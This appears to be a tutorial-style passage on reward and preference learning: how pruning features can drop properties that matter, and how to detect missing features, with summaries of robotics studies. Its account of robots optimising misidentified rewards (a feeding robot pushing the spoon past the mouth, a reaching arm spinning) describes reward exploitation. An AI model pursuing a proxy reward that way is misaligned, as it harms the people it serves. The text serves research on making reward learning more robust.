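Selecting properties, whether from a log of evenings or from judgements about text, produces a short list with a weight for each entry. The list can predict every recorded choice and still lack a property that matters, so researchers have to look for mistakes deliberately.

### Two properties that always rise together

Suppose Ana values pleasure and company equally, so each has a true weight of 1. Every evening in her log has equal amounts of the two. An evening with two units of each is worth 4 to her. A model with a weight of 2 on pleasure and 0 on company gives every logged evening the same value as the true weights do, so it fits her choices equally well, and selection could drop company.

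Now a machine offers her two evenings unlike any in the log:

| Evening | Pleasure | Company | Score with true weights (1, 1) | Score with pruned weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| With friends | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Ana's true score for the evening with friends is 1 point higher than for the solitary evening, so she picks the evening with friends σ(1), or about 73%, of the time. The pruned model puts the solitary evening 4 points ahead and predicts she will pick it 98% of the time.

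A penalty on the weights doesn't solve this. The absolute values add up to 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), so an L1 penalty can't separate them. The squares add up to 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so a penalty on squared weights favours (1, 1). That matches Ana's true weights only by luck, because if she cared about pleasure alone, her log would look the same and the penalty would still favour (1, 1).

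To separate the two, researchers could offer Ana pairs of evenings in which A has one more unit of pleasure than B and one less unit of company. With the true weights, the two evenings are equally good and she picks A half the time. The pruned model puts A 2 points ahead and predicts that she picks it 88% of the time. Suppose she answers 20 such questions and picks A ten times. The evidence in favour of the true weights is then

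0.5²⁰ ÷ (0.881 × 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 5,900 to 1.

The answers won't always be this clear. Each answer that changes from B to A divides the ratio by about 7.4, so a split of 14 to 6 would favour the true weights by only 2 to 1. Ana will pick A at least 14 times in about 6% of such tests even if the true weights are (1, 1).

A bigger trade is more informative. If researchers asked Ana about four pairs like the solitary evening and the one with friends, and she chose friends in three of them, her answers would favour the true weights by about 18,000 to 1. But she may find it hard to predict how much she would enjoy an evening unlike any she has had.

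### Accurate models that produce bad behaviour

*Causal confusion* is the mistake of relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause. Tien, He and colleagues studied it using simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between recordings of a robot's behaviour, using the true reward to decide which recording was better. They tested each network on 1,770 comparisons between new recordings, then trained a robot to maximise the network's score.

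| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the robot trained on it than to the robot trained on the true reward, even though the latter was more successful. The robots' training therefore didn't cause the failures.

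In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower *signed* difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster rotation coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In both tasks, as with Ana's pleasure and company, two quantities were correlated in the data, and the network relied on the wrong one.

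When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%. Removing features with no effect on the true reward helped a great deal with reaching, which is evidence that pruning can be worthwhile. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature there did affect the true reward, and the network had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

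Test accuracy was also a poor guide to which network to use. When the researchers added errors to the answers, some networks reached 99.5% accuracy on comparisons kept back from training but led to worse behaviour than networks that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

The learned rewards were neural networks rather than weighted sums, and no person answered any of the questions. One exception to the failure was a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on speed. There, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true reward about which behaviour was better.

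In a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, adding comparisons of the robot's new behaviour did not correct the mistake. They repeatedly took ten recordings of the latest behaviour, added comparisons involving these recordings to the data, and continued training. After 50 rounds, the behaviour was still poor, although the network was still accurate.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried choosing the comparisons more carefully. They built six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If every successful recording ends with the agent standing on the goal, still water looks like part of the task, and an agent rewarded for still water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

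Chen and colleagues' method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then asks enough questions to place it in a complete ranking. On five of the six tasks, it had a higher average return than three alternatives, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. In a world with lava, its average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. With only five runs per task, they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two other methods that choose their own questions often did no better than ordinary preference learning.

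Other methods use people's reasons as well as their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) turns a person's written reason, such as "avoids collisions", into a direction in the numerical space that represents the robot's behaviour, and makes the reward depend mainly on how behaviour varies in that direction. When the misleading correlations changed, its rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of rival methods. If Ana's stated reason is accurate, the approach should suit her problem, because "I wanted to see people" would separate company from pleasure.

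For text, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine the true reward from those that only correlate with it, such as length, and keeps the latter out of the score.

### Choosing which properties to ask about

With two properties, the missing question is easy to see, but a list of 200 has 19,900 pairs, so a program has to search for useful questions. A common approach is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. Suppose the program considers Ana's true weights and the pruned weights equally likely. A question in which pleasure and company rise by the same amount then has an expected gain of 0 bits, the one-for-one trade has 0.13 bits, and the choice between the solitary evening and the one with friends has 0.47 bits. The program would therefore ask about those two evenings.

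This works only if the program is still uncertain about the weights. If it starts with the weight for company fixed at 0, it will rate every question about company as uninformative.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for the properties a robot should be unsure about. In their example, a person demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee and passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the distance doesn't matter to that person or whether they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

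The method calculates how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with simulated behaviour that either pursues the feature or ignores it, then finds the set of features that the person most probably neglected. Before this step, a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, because people would have no reason to control them. Finally, the robot names the feature the person may have neglected, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

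Twelve people tested three kinds of request for extra demonstrations on a real robot arm. With no guidance, their demonstrations made the learned reward worse by 0.018, on a scale where 1 is the range of true rewards among the test paths. The reward got worse by 0.016 when the robot first showed them what it had learned to do, and improved by 0.021 when it named the feature. The improvement is small, and part of it may come from the fitting method, which gave the named feature extra influence only in the last case.

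In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons, so that people don't have to demonstrate something they have already found difficult. The robot's starting beliefs have three parts:

- For features that the person demonstrated consistently, it keeps the weights it learned.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats the weight as unknown.
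- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to 0.

The questions with the highest expected information gain are then mostly about the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

The researchers simulated two kitchen and tabletop scenes, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and had the demonstrator neglect one or two of the relevant features. On average across all 20 cases, the new starting beliefs led to rewards that were 13% better than those from standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one case.

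The diagnosis can also do harm if it wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, because the robot then discards a good estimate and needs several answers to recover it. When only one feature was neglected, telling people what to focus on helped at first, but the rewards later got worse because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

In a second study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the advice about what to focus on each improved the reward after ten comparisons per task, and they worked better together. People found questions with the advice easier to answer but didn't significantly prefer them, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. In both studies with people, the researchers told participants the robot's goals and supplied the correct diagnosis, so only the simulations tested whether the method could find the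 neglected features.

The diagnosis would miss Ana's problem because it checks the variation in each feature separately. If she consistently chose evenings with plenty of both pleasure and company, both features would look well demonstrated, even though her choices establish only the sum of their weights. The question-picking step could still find the problem, since it starts from the belief that a higher weight on one would mean a lower weight on the other. But if the robot told Ana to think only about other features, her answers couldn't help.

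### Four more checks

Targeted questions deal with the doubts that researchers or their programs have identified. A further procedure can find others:

1. Resample the data and repeat the selection at least 100 times, counting how often each property survives.
2. Test the model on choices in situations unlike those it learned from.
3. Put each dropped property back and see whether any decisions change.
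4. Show the list to the people it describes.

For the first check, researchers draw random samples from the recorded choices, with replacement, each as large as the original set. Each sample contains some choices more than once and omits about 37% of them. Neighbouring evenings tend to be alike, so drawing whole weeks is better, or whole people when a study pools several people's records. The researchers must also repeat every step of the selection on each sample, including the choice of penalty strength, since each step could have gone differently with other data.

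Researchers should count how often combinations of properties survive, as well as single properties. If pleasure survives in 60 of 100 samples and company in 45, each looks doubtful on its own. But if at least one of them survives in all 100, something they share clearly matters, and the data can't show which of the two is responsible.

A high count doesn't prove that a property matters. If pleasure and company always have the same score, their scores will also match in every sample. A program that breaks ties by keeping whichever property comes first on the list would then keep pleasure in all 100 samples and company in none.

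The second check, a transfer test, can catch this mistake. Researchers might fit the model to Ana's ordinary weeks and test it on her holidays, when she sometimes sees friends without going out and sometimes goes out alone. In choices like that between the solitary evening and the evening with friends, Ana picks the option the pruned model ranks higher only 27% of the time.

Tien and colleagues' feeding task shows why the new situations matter. They measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, with 0 meaning equivalent. On the kind of behaviour used for training, the reward learned from answers with errors was closer to the true one (0.136) than the reward learned from perfect answers (0.165). On the behaviour that appeared once robots pursued the rewards, the reward learned from perfect answers was closer (0.130, against 0.164). A test on familiar behaviour would therefore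 have favoured the worse reward. These are averages of only three runs, so the exact distances are uncertain.

The most useful test situations are those a machine would create by acting on the model. Researchers can have the machine plan the ten evenings that the model scores highest and ask Ana to compare each with one she planned herself. If she consistently prefers her own, the model has probably given some property too much weight or dropped one that matters.

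A property can also fail a transfer test because its importance depends on the circumstances. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. If the stove is always cold in the data, distance from it seems irrelevant and selection may drop that feature, which becomes dangerous when someone turns the stove on. The paper's method keeps the feature but learns how its effect changes with the heat. People compare two situations and choose the one in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. In simulations, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as rival methods to reach the same accuracy.

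For the third check, researchers put a dropped property back and look at the whole range of weights that fit the data about equally well. If company has a weight of w, pleasure needs a weight of 2 − w to fit Ana's log. The evening with friends then leads the solitary one by

(2 − w) + 3w − 3(2 − w) = 5w − 4.

Ana is predicted to prefer friends to solitude only if w is above 0.8. As w goes from 0 to 2, the predicted chance that she picks friends rises from 2% to 99.8%, while the fit to her log stays the same. The decision therefore depends on w, which can't be determined from her log, so the machine should ask her before it plans the evening.

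If restoring a dropped property changes none of the machine's decisions at any point in the property's range, leaving it out does no harm for now. That could change when the machine gets new options, so researchers should keep a list of the dropped properties and repeat the check when that happens.

The fourth check is easier for people if the list describes trade-offs instead of weights. Ana can't judge whether 0.7 is the right weight for company, but she can say whether she would travel 40 minutes for an extra hour with friends. She should also see the dropped properties, since she might otherwise forget that company was a candidate.

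Merker and colleagues' first study offers some support for naming properties rather than only showing behaviour. People who watched the robot act on its learned reward gave no better demonstrations than people who received no guidance. But the participants already knew the robot's goals, whereas Ana may be wrong about her own. If she objects that the list lacks company, the best response is to ask her to choose between evenings with more company and evenings with more pleasure. Adding company just because she asked for it would skip the test every other property had to pass.

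### When people differ

Pooling many people's choices can hide a property that matters a lot to a few of them. Suppose 100 people choose between venues. For 95 of them, a step-free entrance makes no difference. The other five use wheelchairs and give it a weight of 3. If two venues are otherwise equally good, the 95 choose at random and the five pick the step-free one 95% of the time. Overall, the step-free venue gets 52.3% of the choices, so a model with one weight for everybody gives the entrance a weight of only 0.09, small enough that almost any penalty or cut-off would drop it.

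The pruned model would still predict most people's choices well. But if a venue with steps is 1 point better in other ways, the model predicts that a wheelchair user will choose it 73% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. Opposite tastes can also cancel out, as Ana's feelings about friends and strangers did, so a pooled weight of 0 on loud music may mean that some people love it and others hate it.

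One remedy is to model each person's weight as the group's average plus a personal difference, with a penalty that keeps the difference small unless the person's choices support a larger one. Researchers can then drop only the properties whose average weight and spread are both small. In the example, the average is 0.15 but the standard deviation is 0.65, which clearly suggests that some people care much more about the property than others.

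Another remedy is to group people with similar weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues again assume that people roughly agree on what each value means. Their method learns one measure of each value for everybody and a separate set of weights for each group.

Each person compares pairs of behaviours, once for each value ("which is safer?") and once overall ("which do you prefer?"). The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences. It then adjusts the measures and weights to fit the answers better, and repeats both steps. The fitting also discourages groups that hardly differ. As the program learns to act on each group's weights, people compare its new behaviour too, so that the measures don't depend only on the original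 recordings.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters, with five sets of weights among them on professionalism and proximity, the two values used in the earlier firefighter simulation. The other had 28 drivers, with 14 sets of weights among them on achievement, safety and comfort. The table gives averages over ten runs. The rival method learns measures of the values from comparisons but doesn't form groups, so the researchers assigned people to its candidate weights afterwards.

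| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences predicted, new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Preferences predicted, rival method | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The method found only four groups of firefighters in eight of the ten runs, so it usually combined people with different weights. This made its predictions only slightly worse. In some runs, two groups with different preferences behaved identically, so the distinction between them made no practical difference there.

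The learned measures agreed with the drivers' own judgements about safety 88% of the time but about comfort only 75% of the time, which makes the weights on comfort harder to interpret. All ten runs began with the same dataset, so the variation between them doesn't show how much the groups would change with a different sample of people.

These simulations are a weak test of whether the method would protect a minority. In the firefighter simulation every set of weights belonged to three simulated people, and in the driver simulation to two, so no group was smaller than the others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also judge the groups by their average accuracy. If a model predicted 97% of choices for 95 people and only 50% for the other five, its average would still be nearly 95%. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy for the worst-served group.

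Real people may also disagree about when a property matters. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study, twelve people taught the robot how circumstances should change its behaviour, and their preferences varied. Two people might give the same average weight to keeping away from a stove, so groups based on average weights would put them together, even if one cares only when the stove is very hot and the other cares as soon as it is warm.

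Resampling won't restore the step-free entrance to the list if each sample contains only about five wheelchair users and the model has one weight for everyone. Showing people the list could, but only if some of them use wheelchairs. Ten people picked at random from the 100 would include none of the five wheelchair users 58% of the time, so researchers need to invite some wheelchair users deliberately.

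## Detecting a property that was never on the list

Suppose Ana is slightly hard of hearing, so she cares a lot about how quiet a place is, but nobody put noise on the list. Pruning can't correct this because it only removes features. Resampling the data or restoring a dropped property doesn't add a feature for noise either, so noise stays missing through every later step.

A property missing from the list may still show in Ana's behaviour. If two restaurants score the same on every listed feature and Ana keeps choosing one of them, no set of weights on those features can explain why. Unexplained behaviour like this is the main sign that a list is incomplete.

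### A pilot who seems to waste time

Armstrong's post *Goal completion* gives the example of a rocket that starts at rest, 36 squares from a space station, and has to stop there. Each turn the rocket moves forward by its current speed, and the pilot can then change the speed by up to 2 in either direction. The pilot loses 1 point for every turn before docking, and another 10 whenever the speed changes by 2, because that makes the passengers uncomfortable.

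A machine watches the pilot to learn the reward function. It has features for time and docking but none for discomfort, so it computes a much faster route than the pilot takes.

| Route | Changes of speed | Squares covered | Turns | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | +1 six times, −1 six times | 15 + 21 = 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Machine | +2 twice, 0 once, +2 twice, −2 four times | 2 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 36 | 9 | 89 |

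Both routes cover the full distance. A change of speed takes effect on the next turn, so the pilot covers 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 squares while speeding up and 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 while slowing down. The machine's route is the fastest possible, because eight turns cover at most 32 squares. (The post also gives the times as 13 and 10 turns in places, but the difference is three turns either way.)

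No useful set of weights on time and docking makes the pilot's route the best one. If delay is bad, the rocket should dock in nine turns, and if delay is good, it should never dock. Weights of zero fit the pilot's behaviour, but only because they make all routes equally good, so they can't predict which route the pilot will take.

A machine could miss this if it compared only feature totals, as many IRL methods do. Suppose each turn counts γ times as much as the one before. A machine that takes the nine-turn route with probability γ³, and otherwise never docks, has the same average totals for time and docking as the pilot. With γ = 0.99, this machine would rush to the station 97% of the time and stay in space forever the other 3%. Researchers therefore need to compare the pilot's and the machine's actions in the same situation, as well as their totals. Armstrong also considers starting the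 rocket from many positions and speeds, but a similar mixture could still match the totals; the machine already has enough observations but is missing a feature.

### Ranking explanations for the gap

To find the missing feature, the machine ranks a list of new candidates by how well each one separates the pilot's actions from the machine's. A feature that depends only on the rocket's position doesn't help, because it has the same value whatever the pilot does there. A feature for changing speed by 2 separates the actions well, because the machine's fast route relies on such changes and the pilot never makes them.

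Two narrower candidates also do well, one for speeding up by 2 and one for slowing down by 2. If the machine adds only the first, its next plan speeds up gently, brakes hard and docks in 11 turns. That is still faster than the pilot, so the machine adds the second as well. It ends up behaving correctly, but with two features representing one property.

The machine needs a limited list of candidates because an unrestricted search always finds an explanation that fits the observed behaviour perfectly but is useless. For example, the machine could invent a feature that equals 1 whenever an action differs from what the pilot did in exactly that situation. A large penalty on this feature reproduces the pilot's route, but it doesn't help with a rocket that starts 50 squares away. The rocket example has 50,000 combinations of position, speed and change of speed, and a separate feature for each could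 fit any behaviour. For Ana, an equally useless feature would be "is one of the restaurants Ana has chosen".

Armstrong suggests listing a few plausible candidates or ranking them by how likely they are before seeing the gap. A language model could also supply candidates, as GPT-4o did for Peng and colleagues' robot. Armstrong adds that the machine could ask people about a candidate before adopting it, which might raise issues they hadn't considered.

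Even the right feature can have an uncertain weight. If we ignore discounting, changing speed by 2 at three well-chosen points would save two turns. The pilot's route is therefore best whenever each such change costs more than two-thirds of a turn. The true cost is ten turns, but we can't tell that from the pilot's behaviour, which would be the same if the cost were one.

In a fuller version of the example, the rocket can also change speed by 3, which kills some passengers and loses 1,000 points. The pilot never changes speed by 2 or by 3, so the machine can't learn that a change of 3 is a hundred times worse than a change of 2. Telling it "never do this" would help a little, but wouldn't show how bad the action is. Armstrong proposes using extreme examples, such as a pilot rushing to deliver urgent medicine. If that pilot changed speed by 2 but never by 3, the machine would learn that discomfort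 is sometimes worth accepting when deaths are not. People could also state a trade-off directly if they already know it.

### How many choices reveal an omission

The pilot makes no errors, so a single route is enough to show that a property is missing from the list. One odd choice by Ana is weak evidence of a missing property because she sometimes picks the option she values less.

Suppose researchers offer her two restaurants that are equal on every listed feature, but one is quieter, and this is worth 0.5 points to her. She picks the quieter one σ(0.5), or about 62%, of the time, while the model predicts 50%. If the model is right, the standard error after n independent choices is 0.5/√n. The unrounded gap is 0.1225, so it reaches two standard errors when

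2 × 0.5/√n = 0.1225, which gives n ≈ 67.

With 67 comparisons, the result would still fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. About 130 comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the omission. If quiet were worth 2 points, she would pick the quieter restaurant 88% of the time, and about seven comparisons would be enough for the result to reach two standard errors.

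This calculation assumes that the same option is always quieter. Researchers who don't know that noise matters can't arrange their pairs that way. If they use many different pairs and the quieter restaurant is option A in half of them, Ana will pick A about half the time and they will see no gap.

Researchers could ask one person about the same pair of restaurants repeatedly, but she would remember her earlier answers. They could instead ask 67 people about the pair, but a 62% to 38% split would then be harder to interpret. Everyone may slightly prefer the quieter restaurant, or 24% may always pick it while the rest choose at random. If researchers test 200 pairs, about nine will show a gap of at least two standard errors by chance, so they need to confirm any gap with new answers.

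A real gap shows that something is wrong with the model, but the cause may not be a missing property. People may tend to pick whichever restaurant appears first. The feature for company may count strangers, or the tenth hour of company may be worth less than the first. The rocket's pilot might wrongly believe that the engine can't change speed by 2. In that case the mistake is about the pilot's options, and adding a feature for discomfort would be the wrong fix.

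### Measuring how well the list explains a correction

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used unexplained behaviour to make a robot arm more cautious. Researchers usually fix β, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses the better option, but this robot estimates it together with the weights. It keeps the length of the weight vector at 1, since otherwise increasing β would have the same effect as scaling up the weights.

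If some set of weights makes the person's action look sensible, the robot assigns a high β to those weights. If the action looks almost random under every set of weights, β is low for all of them, which suggests that the list can't explain what the person is doing. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

For corrections, the robot needs an answer within moments, so it uses a shortcut. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

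β̂ = k ÷ (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the actual push, ‖u\*‖ is that of the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of joints (seven) and λ measures how much people mind the effort. With λ = 1, a push of size 3 gives a β̂ of about 5.9 if 2.9 would have been enough, and about 0.44 if 1 would have been enough. For example, someone who turns a tilted cup upright may also lower the arm slightly. If the robot has a feature for height but none for tilt, the turn looks like a very wasteful way to lower the arm.

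Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The results depended on what people were trying to do:

- When they kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights.
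- When they kept it away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, confidence was low for every set of weights.
- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, single demonstrations gave unclear results even though the property was on the list. The feature favoured dropping to the table at once, but people lowered the cup gradually.

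The last two results best show the method's limits. A listed property that happens to vary with the missing one can hide the omission, and a poorly defined feature can look like an omission. The method did identify the table feature when given all twelve demonstrations, so more data helped in that case.

Twelve other people then corrected the arm while it was moving. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the researchers included the relevant feature in one task and left it out of the other. A robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every correction when the feature was missing, but there was no significant difference when it was present.

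Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes from the robot that estimated β, but didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach a robot to hold the cup upright. The researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand, so their corrections were probably clearer than the ones people would make at home.

A longer list makes an omission less likely, but it also makes any remaining omission harder to detect without more data. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more a robot's model can represent, the more easily it can explain behaviour caused by something outside the model, treating the remainder as small errors. With 200 features and 90 evenings, infinitely many sets of weights will usually fit Ana's whole log, so nothing she does will look unexplained.

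### Asking the person to teach the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues have the robot stop when the estimated β falls below a threshold and ask the person to teach it a new feature. The person guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a safe distance away.

The order of positions provides the training data, so the person doesn't have to give any numbers. A trace with 20 recorded positions contains 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, and in each pair the earlier position should have more of the property. Ten such traces give 1,900 comparisons. A neural network learns a feature from them, treating the starting points of all the traces as roughly equal in the property, and likewise the end points. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the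 original unexplained correction to update the weight.

The researchers tested six features, including distance from the table, the angle of a cup and distance from a person. They compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 random positions of the arm. The learned features were more accurate than an untrained network, and generally improved with more traces. The hardest feature penalised colliding with either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The learned version captured only its general shape.

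The researchers made the task easier by giving the network either the positions or the orientations of the arm and objects, because it tended to rely on accidental correlations when it received both. Someone therefore had to know whether the missing property concerned position or orientation.

In a later version, Bobu and colleagues gave a robot part of the list and had it learn the missing feature this way. They found that the resulting reward worked better in new situations than one a network learned from the raw state and the known features.

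Ana could do something similar by ranking five restaurants by how easy it is to hold a conversation in them, which would give ten comparisons. But she would first have to realise that noise was the problem. The robot can detect that its list doesn't explain a correction, but it relies on the person to know what is missing.

People may find it hard to detect a missing property. In one part of Merker and colleagues' study with a real robot arm, all twelve participants watched the robot act on what it had learned, then gave new demonstrations. They often misidentified which feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four possibilities. Identifying a property that nobody has mentioned is probably harder.

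### Learning an extra feature from choices

A program can also try to learn the missing feature without asking anyone to describe it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues started with four features of driving: staying in lane, keeping up speed, pointing in the right direction and avoiding the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of routes that the program had chosen for them, then a standard set of 75. The researchers trained a small neural network on 70 of the first 100 answers to learn one additional feature, and used the other 30 to choose between training runs.

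On the 75 standard pairs, the extra feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for every driver except one, whose choices the original four features already predicted best. Testing on separate pairs was essential because the network had about 600 adjustable numbers and only 70 answers to learn from, so it could easily have fit those answers perfectly without being able to predict other choices.

The extra feature also made the best route differ between drivers, whereas almost everyone had the same best route with the original features. The new routes stayed on the road and avoided collisions for all the drivers whose predictions had improved.

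The new feature is hard to interpret. For one driver, it was highest when the car pointed straight ahead, stayed on the road, and was just to the left of the other car. Katz and colleagues interpret this position as a sign that the driver wanted to keep up with traffic. Much of the feature overlaps with properties already on the list, so some of the improvement may come from measuring those properties better rather than from adding a new one.

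The network also couldn't tell whether the car was ahead of or behind the other one, because its input included only the distance between them. When the researchers added relative position and speed, they found that this driver preferred to be ahead. Similarly, a network that receives the price, location and menu of every restaurant can't learn a feature for noise unless noise varies with one of these. Even when a network builds the features, then, part of the problem remains, because someone still has to choose inputs that carry the relevant information.

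The choice of questions may also limit the method. The program picked the first 100 pairs using only the original four features, so nothing ensured that other features varied. Katz and colleagues suggest that future versions could alternate between learning features and choosing questions.

### Recent methods that still need the list

Merker and colleagues (2026) look for listed features that people failed to demonstrate properly. Their method is a useful complement to these, but it assumes that the candidates are already on the list, so it can't add a missing property such as noise to Ana's.

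Even if someone had listed noise as a feature, the language model that filters out irrelevant features might remove it. Its instructions are to accept a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad result for a typical person, and to reject unclear cases. That is a sensible way to avoid asking about a banana on the table, but Ana isn't typical in how much she cares about noise.

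Merker and colleagues' robot advises people on what to focus on, and this advice can also hide an omission from the list. If Ana follows it and thinks only about travel time, her answer won't show that she would have preferred the quieter restaurant. Researchers looking for omissions should therefore ask some questions without giving advice.

### When the teacher and the learner see different features

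A good demonstration can mislead a learner that lacks the right features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can move left or right but can't stay still, and it can observe only whether it is in the middle cell.

The best behaviour is to go right and alternate between the last two cells, which earns a long-run average of 0.75 per step. But going left and alternating between the first two cells visits the middle equally often, so the learner might do that instead and earn −0.75. A more cautious teacher could demonstrate alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. This earns 0.25, and its mirror image loses only 0.25.

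The cautious demonstration also looks sensible if the learner assumes that the middle cell is valuable. A test for unexplained behaviour would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the learner lacks a feature for every cell that affects the reward.

Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* to measure how much a learner's missing features could matter:

ρ = the largest value of w\*·v, where v has a length of at most 1 and changes nothing the learner can observe.

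Here w\* is the row of true weights, scaled so that its length is 1. If the learner sees only some of the features, ρ is the length of the part of w\* that covers the features it doesn't see. Ana's earlier weights were 1 for company, 0.5 for novelty and −1 for travel, and the length of that row is √(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.5. Leaving out novelty gives a risk of 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, and leaving out company gives 0.67. Leaving out both company and travel gives 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

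Suppose a learner matches the teacher's totals on every feature it can observe. Their true rewards then differ by at most the risk ρ times the distance between their full feature totals, which include the features the learner can't observe. When the risk is low, the learner is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as the teacher. It may still do well when the risk is high, if it happens to match the teacher on the features it can't observe.

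This also suggests extending the learner's list by adding whichever feature lowers the risk most. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* reports that in experiments this worked consistently better than adding features at random, and about as well as choosing them directly by how much they improved performance. But calculating the risk requires the true weights, including those on the missing features. The method therefore suits an engineer who knows what matters for driving and has to decide which sensor to add to a car, but it can't help researchers who have never thought of noise discover that it matters.

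### Omissions that leave no trace

Some omissions can't be detected from the data. If every restaurant in Ana's town were equally quiet, noise would never influence her choices, and no test of those choices could reveal that it matters to her. The omission would show up only when she visited a noisier town.

Adding the property to the list wouldn't necessarily solve this. Merker and colleagues' method treats low variation in a feature as a sign of careful control, so a feature that stayed constant because of the surroundings could look well taught.

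Other omitted properties do affect people's choices, but their effects look like random errors. Suppose each extra hour of company is worth 1 point to Ana, and being the quieter of two restaurants is worth 2 points. Researchers offer her many pairs in which A has one more hour of company than B, and A is quieter in half of them. She picks A σ(3), or 95%, of the time when it is quieter and σ(−1), or 27%, of the time when it isn't, which averages to 61%.

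A model that omits noise can fit this average perfectly by giving company a weight of 0.45 instead of 1. Its predictions look accurate, and Ana seems rather careless. When A has two more hours of company, the model predicts that she will choose it 71% of the time, and the true figure is 74%. It would take about 900 comparisons for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

Asking the same questions twice is a much better test here. If Ana's errors were random, as the model assumes, her two answers to the same question would agree about 52% of the time. They agree about 76% of the time because noise affects both answers in the same way. Around 19 repeated pairs are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. Researchers should wait a few weeks between the two rounds and swap the order of the options, since memory or a habit of picking the first option would also change how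 often the answers agree. The test doesn't identify the missing property, but it shows that some of what looked like carelessness was consistent.

No version of these tests can detect a value that people have never had occasion to act on. Before aeroplanes, landowners never had to choose between controlling the air high above their land and being able to fly across the country, so their behaviour couldn't show how they would choose. Ana may never have had to decide how much of her free time she would give up to look after a sick parent. Researchers can ask her to imagine it, but her answer may poorly predict what she would want if it happened.

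People who have already been in that situation can suggest properties to add to the list, such as the parent's independence or time to rest. But their choices may not show how much Ana would care about those properties, and if the situation is new to everyone, there is nobody to ask.

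## Acting on a list that may be incomplete

If noise is missing from Ana's list, a machine that only predicts her choices will get a few restaurants wrong. A machine that books her evenings can do more damage, because it searches for the restaurant that scores highest on the listed properties and will book one with slightly better food however loud it is. How much Ana loses depends on which property is missing and how extensively the machine searches.

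### The argument that value is fragile

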